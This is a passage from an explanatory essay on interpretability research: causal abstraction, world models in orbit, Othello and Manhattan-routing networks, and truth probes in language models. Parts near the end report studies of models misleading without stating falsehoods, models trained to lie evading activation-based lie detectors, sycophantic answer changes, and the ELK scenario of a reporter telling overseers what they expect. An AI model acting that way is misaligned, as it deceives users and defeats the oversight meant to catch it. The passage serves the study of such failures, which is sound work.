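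Sutter and colleagues think the assumptions are roughly true of many real networks, and they prove that transformers with random weights almost always satisfy the second. But it can fail when a layer discards information, and this can rule out some explanations however flexible the mapping is. For example, a layer that kept only the average of two points on a clock face would have the same activations for 9 + 5 and 5 + 9. No mapping could recover which number came first, so an algorithm that needs the first number at that stage couldn't match that layer.

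The theorem shows that a mapping exists but not that anyone could find it, so the researchers also trained mappings. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations matched the expected algorithm well in the early layers and much less well in the third. A flexible non-linear mapping gave a nearly perfect match in every layer, and a match of over 80 per cent even for a network with random weights. For one of their three candidate algorithms, which starts by copying the first object, no mapping got far above 50 per cent. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear mapping wasn't powerful enough to match it.

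The next experiment used Pythia, a family of language models. In a typical test sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose a name. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size when their weights were still random. These models couldn't do the task, which violates the theorem's fifth assumption, so the result goes beyond what the theorem covers. In such a case, a perfect result on the interchange test is no evidence that the network carries out the proposed steps.

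### Ways of choosing

The most obvious remedy is to allow only rotations and similar linear mappings, to which the theorem doesn't apply. In the largest Pythia model tested, the match with a linear mapping improved during training roughly in step with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't turn it into a formal argument. The linear mapping also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have been doing part of the task.

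One justification for allowing only linear mappings is that each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of activations. It can therefore use a linearly stored quantity immediately, while other quantities may take further layers to extract. But later layers could do that extraction, so this doesn't rule out non-linear storage. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites small networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, although it reports no known case in a large pretrained language model as of 2025. It also cites neuroscientists who think even linear mappings are too permissive.

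*Parasite Features* (2026) supports that second worry. It shows that some linear mappings can imitate a proposed variable by linking features that have no causal connection. With a mapping more flexible than a rotation, the subject's gender could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But rotations alone failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility, so the right restriction seems to vary by case.

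Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation. This sensibly excludes a giant look-up table, but in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, neither simplicity nor the number of parts used could single out one explanation. They doubt that we should reject a completely different account just because it needs one more unit. With mappings, we also have to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match, and nobody has a principled way to decide. The same problem arose in the debate about probes, where researchers compared the trained network with a random one. Making that comparison for mappings at least shows when the mapping could have produced the match by itself.

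New inputs provide a stronger test. Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names, and it did badly on sentences with different names. It had presumably learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to read their order. But the same kind of mapping did well on new sentences with familiar names, so the inputs have to be new in a way that matters to the explanation.

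If two procedures always give the same answers, researchers can't tell them apart by testing new inputs alone. They also have to look inside the network or disturb it. Zhong and colleagues got useful evidence by removing circles, because the pizza and clock procedures make different mistakes when damaged. A researcher choosing between two explanations should look for an intervention like this, where the explanations predict different results, before considering which is simpler.

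We could also accept several explanations. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it lets us predict or control the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also accepts that one network can match an algorithm in several ways, and compares networks using compressed versions of their circuits.

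That may be all that matters to an engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour. But judging whether a unit is accurate requires knowing what it represents. Suppose a fault in network A lowers the counting unit's activation from 2 to 1 when both inputs are 1. The unit is now wrong if it represents how many inputs are 1, but still right if it represents "at least one input is 1". The second unit's activation is 1, and the output layer subtracts twice that from the counting unit's activation, so the network outputs −1 instead of 0. The counting explanation accounts for this mistake, while under the other explanation we would have to look for a fault somewhere else.

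## When prediction succeeds without the expected target: orbits and street maps

An astronomer who has recorded a planet's position every week can predict its next position in two ways. She can fit an ellipse to the record, as Johannes Kepler did in the seventeenth century, and follow it forward, allowing for the planet's greater speed nearer the star. Or she can use Isaac Newton's law of gravitation to calculate the star's current pull on the planet and how far that pull will bend its path. Like the clock and pizza algorithms, these methods give the same answers. But Kepler's method requires the size and shape of the whole orbit, while Newton's requires the force at one moment, so networks that learned them would have different sub-tasks.

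Newton's procedure needs only the last two positions. If we choose units in which the star's mass times the gravitational constant is 1, a planet at position r has the acceleration a = −r/|r|³, and its next position is approximately

r_next = 2r_now − r_previous + a(Δt)²

where Δt is the time between records. Suppose a planet circles the star at a distance of 1, Δt is 0.2, and the last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). The acceleration is (−1, 0), so the formula gives (0.980, 0.199). Continuing round the circle leads to the same point, to three decimal places.

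The predictions differ if something besides the star affects the planet. Suppose a push raises the planet's speed by 10 per cent, putting it on an elliptical orbit that takes 42 per cent longer to complete. Newton's procedure will predict the new orbit once it has two positions from after the push, but an ellipse fitted to the whole record will fit neither orbit well. If the training data contain no pushes, a perfect score on them can't show which procedure a network uses.

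A *proxy* is a property that coincides with the expected target on the training data but can differ from it elsewhere. Snow was a proxy for wolves in this sense. For someone who expects a network to track force, the shape of the orbit is a proxy, because the ellipse and the planet's position on it determine the planet's acceleration when the orbit is undisturbed.

### A network trained on orbits

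In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The input listed the positions of the star and planets at regular intervals, and the final task was to predict the next positions. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so every planet moved in an ellipse, and fitting ellipses would have been enough to do the task.

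On new solar systems, the network's predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming each planet had stayed where it was.

To find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and his team tested its *inductive bias*. Many different rules fit any small set of examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of those rules over others. The team invented a quantity that depended only on the state that matters in Newtonian mechanics (relative positions, relative velocities and masses). They then trained 100 copies of the network a little further, each on its own set of 100 examples of the quantity, and recorded each copy's predictions for other inputs.

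A network that extrapolates from the Newtonian state should give similar predictions for inputs with similar states. This network often gave different predictions for similar states, and similar predictions for very different ones.

The researchers also trained the network further to predict the force itself. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points on our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. For comparison, they used a simple program that had the true state and guessed from the two most similar examples, and it predicted those forces well.

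They then moved to 10,000 simulated solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the forces the network predicted. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search recovered this law from the comparison program's predictions for all five samples they tried. It produced a different formula for each sample of the network's predictions, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five formulas didn't contain the distance.

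The results are good evidence that the network's force predictions didn't follow Newton's law. They give much weaker support to Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same further-trained network, and symbolic regression returns some formula even when no short formula fits well.

Access to the planets' masses also gave the comparison program an advantage. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same orbit, so a list of positions contains hardly any information about mass. The researchers reduced this problem by including two true force values from every test system in the further training. For our own solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the masses. The network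 still did badly, so the missing masses can't be the whole explanation.

### The same test on Othello

The inductive bias test gives a puzzling result for Othello, because earlier interventions had shown that Othello-GPT used a representation of the board. Vafa's team trained their own transformer on Othello games, and its top prediction was almost always a legal move. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labeled examples, and calculated two scores from its predictions on other move sequences. The first score measures how often sequences that lead to the same board get the same prediction, and the second measures how often sequences that lead to different boards get different predictions. On both, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model's.

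| Transformer | Same board, same prediction | Different boards, different predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights before the test | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello before the test | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Training on Othello made the transformer no better at treating identical boards alike, and worse at distinguishing different ones. This may be partly because it tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. Its score for distinguishing boards was 0.458 when their legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed. The final task requires legal moves, so a network could learn to group boards this way without learning every disc.

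But training on Othello helped a great deal when the new quantity was a natural feature of the board instead of a random label. The transformer trained on Othello correctly predicted which colour had more discs 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights. The network had therefore probably learned something about the board. It may have represented most of the board without relying on that representation when learning arbitrary labels from 100 examples.

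### Giving the network a shorter memory

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) think the design of the orbit network made force hard to learn. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own symbol, with nothing to indicate which intervals were neighbours. Liu's team examined the codes the released network had learned for these symbols and found that the best linear reading explained only about 86 per cent of the variation in position. They argue that a network without a good spatial map can't calculate distances reliably, let alone gravitational force.

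That argument may be premature, because the network predicted positions far more precisely than this reading of its input codes would allow. It probably recovers the positions in some other way, perhaps in later layers. Liu and colleagues accept that it could store the map non-linearly.

They then trained new networks on simpler orbits around a single star. The inputs were ordinary numbers instead of symbols, and the researchers added random noise during training so that the networks would learn to handle their own small errors. They also varied the network's memory, the number of past positions it could use. They used linear probes to look for force and for the ellipse's measurements, such as its length and width. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in each quantity the best probe explained.

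| Memory | Force | Measurements of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 positions | 90% | 99.8% |

So a short memory made force easier to read from the network, while a long memory made the ellipse easier to read. The networks with a long memory also predicted more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which affects a fit to the whole orbit less than a calculation from the latest positions.

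This is a good example of a design choice favouring one sub-task over another while the final task stays the same, but the evidence comes only from probes, not interventions. Both probes did fairly well on both networks, presumably because the quantities are closely related. A network with a short memory could still be working out ellipses, because every orbit in this experiment had a star of the same mass, and two positions a known time apart are then usually enough to determine the ellipse. The push wouldn't help here, because a network that retains only two positions would lose the old orbit whichever procedure it used.

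### Directions through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) had earlier asked whether transformers could learn a street map from directions alone. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of moves, such as north or south-west. The researchers built the routes from taxi records and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but never gave the networks the map. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks.

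Nearly all the turns that each network predicted were legal. This is weaker evidence of a map than it sounds, because a network can sometimes choose legal moves without keeping track of anything. The researchers describe a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random will nearly always make a legal move, because columns are rarely full.

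A stricter test compares two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Any legal continuation of one is also legal for the other, so a network that had a perfect map and always tracked its position correctly would accept the same continuations for both. The researchers also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen move with a random legal one, so that the network had to find a new way to the destination.

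| Training routes | Score for accepting the same continuations (1 = perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of moves | Detours at 10% | Detours at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The networks trained on shortest routes failed after very few detours. The random-walk network was much more robust, although its success fell to 51 per cent when the researchers replaced 75 per cent of its moves with the legal move it rated least likely.

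The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. They collected routes for 6,400 pairs of starting points and destinations, and their program used real streets wherever these could explain the moves. Even for the random-walk network, the program had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could produce such a bad map, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's real street map. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering it.

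### A driver who is lost but has a good map

But directions can go wrong either because the map is bad or because the driver is mistaken about where she is on it. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the inside of the random-walk network and found a remarkably good map.

The researchers averaged the network's activations for each intersection to find a pattern that marked it. Then, in 200 cases where the taxi was one move from its destination, they replaced the pattern for its position with the pattern for another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. The network chose the right move for the new position 93 per cent of the time. It never chose that move without the replacement, and chose it only 8 per cent of the time when they inserted patterns for random intersections. This is good evidence that the network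 uses the patterns to represent the taxi's position.

To test for streets, they inserted the pattern for one intersection, supplied a move and checked which other pattern grew most. For 76.6 per cent of streets, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most. A separate mechanism tracked the direction of the destination. When they removed it, more than 99 per cent of moves were still legal, but the network reached only 23 per cent of distant destinations, down from 94 per cent.

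The network makes illegal moves mainly when it misrepresents the taxi's position. It stores patterns for thousands of intersections in a small part of its activation space, so the patterns overlap. If the pattern for the taxi's real position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may then output a move that is legal there but not at the real position. This happens mostly late in long rides when the destination is still far away, which was very rare in training. The typical training destination was 9 moves from the start, compared with 32 in the routes used to draw the map.

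When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the network's signal for the correct position throughout each ride, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success in their version of the detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. The second improvement is modest, so a weak position signal may not be the only cause of the detour failures. Still, the network's map had been judged partly from directions it gave after its position signal had failed, and those directions are poor evidence about the map. The earlier check with random errors didn't rule this out, because the network's real errors cluster in particular situations.

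The original conclusion holds up better for the other two networks. With the same method, Beckmann's team could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17.1 per cent in the one trained on altered shortest routes. Both networks still contained usable information about the direction of the destination, which might explain why they did well on familiar routes despite a poor map, but badly after detours.

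### Functional concept proxies

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) defines a *functional concept proxy* as something inside a network that plays the same causal role as a human concept in every task in a given set, but not in at least one task outside that set. For example, a physicist's concept of force helps her predict an orbit and work out how thick a bridge cable should be. A network's measurements of an ellipse could replace the concept in the orbit task but would be no use for the bridge.

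Snow was a different kind of proxy because it was a property of the photographs, whereas a functional concept proxy is part of the network. Boge avoids saying that networks have concepts, partly because a person can combine a concept with many others and enrich it as she learns, and he thinks it is unclear whether networks trained in the usual way can do this.

He suggests that researchers can expose a proxy by slightly altering the task and looking at the network's mistakes. Adding detours alters the task in this way, and so does having an orbit network predict forces. But the random-walk network made mistakes on detours even though it had a good map, so a mistake on an altered task doesn't always reveal a proxy.

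A proxy can also be better than the concept it replaces. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people around him. Boge's "Actually Smart Hans Problem" is the opposite case, in which a network succeeds by using a feature that generalises well but that people can't recognise or don't have a concept for. We understand the ellipse, but researchers who had never heard of Kepler might probe a long-memory network only for force. They would find a match of about 90 per cent and might conclude that the network had learned the physics only moderately well, because they had missed the quantity it encodes almost perfectly.

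### Bad at force or good at ellipses

The original orbit network might represent Newtonian force badly, or it might represent ellipses well and not represent force at all. In the second case, its poor force predictions wouldn't be errors in its representation of the orbit. The Vafa team suspects that the network instead relies on a collection of rough rules that amount to neither ellipses nor Newtonian force.

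To show that the network represents force badly, researchers would have to find an internal quantity that later layers use as a force. For instance, doubling that quantity should make the predicted path bend about twice as sharply at the next step. If its normal values were also wrong, we could reasonably say that the network misrepresents the force.

To show that the network represents ellipses well, researchers could replace the encoded shape of one orbit with that of another and see whether the predictions follow the new ellipse. If they do, researchers would have a reason to choose the ellipse as the target besides its good match with the activations. They could also push a planet partway through its recorded orbit. A network that fits one ellipse to a long record should then wrongly predict a drift back towards the old orbit. This evidence would be weaker on its own, because pushes don't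 occur in the training data and the network might handle them badly for some other reason.

The published orbit experiments don't include these interventions. Judging by the probes, Liu's long-memory networks probably track ellipses. The original network may too, since it also had a long record to work from, but nobody has shown this because Liu's team looked only at its input codes.

The failed force predictions don't show that the original network didn't represent force, because further training changed the network. The original might calculate force in an early layer, use it to predict the next position and keep no trace of it in the last layer, where a new output would normally read from. Vafa's team say their test concerns how a model learns, "rather than what's encoded in its fixed representations". The results also depend on the amount of further training. The Othello transformer's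 score for distinguishing boards rose from 0.363 after training on 10 examples to 0.853 after 500, but its score for treating identical boards alike fell from 0.862 to 0.578.

They also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and a few values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. The models mostly predicted the other values poorly, although they had trained on a great deal of text about physics. This result raises a similar doubt, because a model can fail to apply a law to unlabeled numbers even if it represents that law and uses it elsewhere.

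The force experiments are still some evidence that the orbit network doesn't represent force. If it had force readily available, a few examples should have been enough to teach it to report force. And a scientist who wants to apply the network to new problems has good reason to care how it extrapolates, whatever it represents. But to find out what the original network used, researchers have to leave its weights unchanged and alter its activations, as Beckmann's team did with the taxi network.

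## Whether a language model represents truth

A language model's final task is to predict the next word, and one possible sub-task is tracking which statements are true. As with force in the orbit network, people hope to find truth represented inside the model, but other quantities might be nearly as useful for making the predictions.

There is reason to expect a language model to represent truth, because doing so would help it predict text. A model continuing "She dropped the ice cube into the hot tea, and it" will do better if it has the right information about ice. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares such a model to an investor who cares only about profit but still needs beliefs about which companies will do well. The paper is responding to critics who argued that a system built only to predict words can't be sensitive to truth. It says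 they confuse what the system is for with how it works.

But Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether models track truth as a largely empirical question, because theorists have described conditions in which accurate beliefs bring an animal no advantage, or in which it does better without forming beliefs at all. Besides, much of what people write is false. To continue a horoscope, a model needs information about what astrologers say, whether or not it is true. It could continue an encyclopedia article in the same way, by keeping track of what encyclopedias say.

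### Four targets that usually agree

A language model that appears to represent whether a statement is true could be representing any of at least four properties: whether the statement is true, whether many people believe it, whether people are likely to write it, or whether a human judge is likely to mark it correct. The last property matters because developers usually train chat models further on people's ratings of their answers.

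Each row of this table separates one property from the other three. The judge is a busy person who looks up facts in a children's encyclopedia and checks only the rough size and last digit of sums.

| Statement | True | Widely believed | Likely to be written | Likely to be marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste and touch. | no | yes | yes | yes |
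| The largest desert on Earth is Antarctica. | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A grand piano is heavier than a sandwich. | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4,817 × 3,962 = 19,085,954 | no | no | no | yes |

The first statement leaves out the sense of balance. Levinstein and Herrmann found it in a real set of scientific statements for testing language models. The correct product in the last row is 19,084,954.

Most statements in such tests resemble "Paris is in France", which gets a "yes" in every column. A probe that does well on them could be detecting any of the four properties, or one of several others that Levinstein and Herrmann list, such as "true and easy to verify online" or "true and contains no negation".

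### Probes with and without labels

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained nonlinear probes on labeled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested each probe on a subject it hadn't seen. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA 30b, an early model from Meta. The probes were right about 69 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the subject and the layer. Few of the statements contained a "not", so they added some that did, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

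The probes were right on 81 to 83 per cent of the plain scientific statements but only 37 to 41 per cent of the negated ones, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have been right on about 18 per cent of the negated statements, because it would get a negated statement right only when it got the plain one wrong. So the probes probably responded to the negation in some way, but they didn't reliably reverse their answers, as a probe that tracked truth would. Adding the plain scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to between 53 and 60 per cent.

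Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to avoid labels altogether, because people can't supply them for questions they can't answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". A probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to reduce the average over all questions of

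L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is the consistency condition. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could meet this condition by always giving 0.5, and the second term penalises that. L is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. The researchers also subtract the average activations of the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word.

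Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for any general preference for one answer, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy didn't fall. This suggested that the probe relied on something that stayed the same when the output changed.

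The method worked much worse on Levinstein and Herrmann's statements and their negations. The probes brought L close to zero but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. The lowest possible score is 50 per cent, because the method does not determine which answer means "true". In two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned to separate sentences containing "not" from sentences without it.

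Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can get a perfect score on this formula by detecting any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and let the probe give p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is 0. The second term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0.

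The proof doesn't show that training would ever produce such a probe, so the researchers also ran experiments. In one, they gave Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model film reviews with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each text. Many of the resulting probes perfectly separated the "Banana" texts from the "Shed" texts, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. In a more realistic version, each text said that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random, and the probes tracked her opinion. With a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times to get an equally clear result.

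Stricter logical conditions would exclude the letter z but not every alternative to truth. The probabilities that a statement is "true and widely believed" and that it is "false or not widely believed" also add up to 1. If Alice's opinions are consistent, "Alice believes it" satisfies the rules of logic just as well as "it is true" does.

### Tests on newer models

Researchers have since tested truth probes on larger, newer models and more varied statements. They usually report a score called AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks the false statement higher scores 0.

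Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate linear probe on every layer of several small models. The following results are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. All but the first come from layer 25.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France" (layers 4 to 10) | The same kind of statement with "not" | about 0 |
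| One-step sums | Statements about one or two cities, some with "not" | 0.96 |
| One-step sums, with a request to judge correctness | The same, with the request | 1.0 |
| Counting how many of two cities are in a country | Counting how many of five are | 0.57 |
| Two-step sums | Three-step sums | below 0.65 |

The second and third rows show strong transfer. A probe trained only on arithmetic can sort statements about cities almost perfectly, which would be surprising if it were detecting something specific to arithmetic. Transfer breaks down when the model has to keep track of intermediate results. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82 on them, so an inability to count doesn't fully explain the failure.

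The first row shows that probes on early layers respond to a mixture of truth and the presence of "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handles negation well. This difference between layers can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's failures, because they used the last layers of their model. Their nonlinear probes and different statements may also have contributed. Poulis and colleagues report that an earlier paper, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), likewise found that probes transferred well across simple logical changes but less well to difficult question sets.

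The direction that separates true statements from false ones can also change with the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities, the direction became almost unrelated to the one for the bare statements. Different phrasings of the question gave directions very similar to one another. Perhaps the model does something when asked to judge a statement that it doesn't do when only reading one.

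*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and transferred well to the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on cases where the model had changed its answer to please a user who claimed to be an expert.

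They did equally badly on a set in which the user asks the model to play a dishonest person. In that set, though, a true statement counts as the lie because the user expects a false one, so a probe that tracked truth perfectly would score 0. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their sets together did well on all of them, which they take as evidence for a general truth direction. But a probe that succeeds on both ordinary statements and the reversed set can't be tracking truth alone, and seems to also use some information about what the user expects.

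The model also may not use the general direction. Pushing the activations along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing them along the general direction made its performance slightly worse.

The most direct test of the rival targets comes from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, who used Llama 3.3 70B and two of Google's Gemma models. They built three sets of statements in which truth and a rival point in opposite directions:

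- In the first, earlier examples reward wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes the more likely thing for the model to write.
- In the second, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, for instance that 7 × 6 = 13.
- In the third, the model has to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

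The researchers tried eight probes from earlier work, and each failed at least one of these tests. Many also failed to flag falsehoods when the model played a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A new probe, trained partly on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three tests and did best overall. This is progress, although the same team designed the probe and the tests.

Even this probe may detect what the assistant would normally say rather than what is true. In the role-playing experiment, von Klinski and colleagues wanted to detect departures from the model's normal answers, so they kept only questions that it normally answers correctly. The normal answer is therefore also the true answer on every question, and scores on that set can't distinguish the two possibilities.

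Engineers mostly want truth probes for catching deception, but detecting deception is a different task from detecting falsehood. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. A truth probe can correctly classify such a statement as true and still miss the deception. *Did you lie*, a LessWrong post about a comparison of lie detectors, reports that detectors worked better on more capable models when researchers asked the model to lie, but that every detector based on activations did much worse when researchers had trained the model to lie.

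### Asking a system what it knows

Better labels would help with some of these problems, but not with the one described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system takes certain actions. Suppose one set of actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond, the system presumably has to work out that the picture will be there.

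The developers add a second output, a "reporter", which uses the system's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train the reporter on easy cases, where people can be sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters would do equally well on these cases.

The *direct translator* expresses the system's own information about what is in the vault, and where, in human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would conclude.

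| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator | Correct label available for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | "Yes" | "Yes" | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | "No" | "No" | yes |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | "No" | "Yes" | no |

The reporters differ only where people can't check the answers, so they have the same training error, and it isn't clear which one training would produce. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator has lower error, because it reproduces their mistakes. The human simulator is a version of the fourth rival from the earlier table, "likely to be marked correct", and labeling easy cases more carefully can't rule it out.

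The vault is imaginary, and Christiano and colleagues looked for cases where a training method could fail, not to estimate how often it would. But a truth probe is a simple reporter, and people trained it on statements they could label.

Researchers might try to separate the two reporters by changing the system's information about the diamond while leaving the predicted video alone. This should change the translator's answer but not the simulator's. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a related proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to the system's internal state. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers and pick any situation that fits the video. Its answers would then change, but not because of the diamond. To check that they change for the right reason, researchers would need to know which part of the internal state represents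 the diamond.

### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accept that no single test will identify a representation of truth and propose four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees. *Accuracy* requires that what a probe reads from the model is mostly right on statements we would expect the model to get right. *Coherence* requires the representation to be consistent with logic and meaning, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup". *Uniformity* requires that one way of reading the activations works for every subject. *Use* requires that the model relies on the representation to determine its output, as a person relies on beliefs.

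A probe can be accurate without reading anything the model treats as true, so a representation of truth must also be one the model uses. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. She can make excellent forecasts by reversing his, but her forecasts aren't his beliefs, and he doesn't use them to decide which shares to buy. We could test for use by asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If the model uses its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry", pushing that representation towards "false" should make it stop recommending the umbrella.

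By these standards, the evidence from recent models is good for simple facts. The probes are accurate, and in the middle layers they handle negation. The evidence for uniformity is more mixed, because transfer fails for counting and longer sums. But Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity partly as a matter of convenience, since a model that tracked truth differently in each subject would still be tracking it, only in a way that is hard for us to read. The evidence for use is the weakest, given the results when Ying and colleagues pushed activations along the general direction.

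Accuracy is an awkward item on the list because we need to know a representation's target to judge whether it is accurate, yet here its accuracy is part of the argument that its target is truth. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to Donald Davidson's "principle of charity", which holds that someone trying to understand an unknown language has to start by assuming that its speakers are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.

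That assumption can fail, so it isn't viciously circular. If a probe reads a direction as "true" and its readings match the labels on thousands of simple statements, that match is evidence against many other interpretations of the direction, such as sentence length. But we can't also use that match to test the model's accuracy; that requires new statements.

The match also can't distinguish truth from other properties that agree with it on every labeled statement. People can label only what they have settled, so Herrmann and Levinstein exclude questions such as whether humans have free will. "True" and "accepted by experts" will therefore nearly always agree in the data. Some statements avoid this problem because they can be labeled without relying on anyone's opinion. For example, a computer can check large sums, and the chance of drawing a purple ball from an urn of six yellow balls and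 four purple ones is 0.4 whatever anyone thinks.

For other statements, how the model uses a signal can provide evidence of whether the signal represents truth, even if the model is wrong about the statement. Suppose researchers reverse the supposed truth signal for "The largest desert on Earth is Antarctica". If the signal represents truth, the model's answer to "Which desert is the largest?" should change, while its answer to "Which desert would most people name?" should stay the same. If the signal represents popular belief, only the second answer should change. The test would work equally well if the model had initially named the wrong desert as the largest.

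## What protein structure predictors represent

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard types and are called residues once they are part of the chain. Most chains fold into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. A structure predictor's final task is to work out that shape from the order of the residues. Laboratories can measure the shape, so researchers who study these predictors don't have to separate the truth from popular or expert opinion.

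DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 became famous in 2020 through CASP14, a blind test in which entrants predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The error measure leaves out the worst-fitting 5 per cent of residues.

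### From sequence to shape

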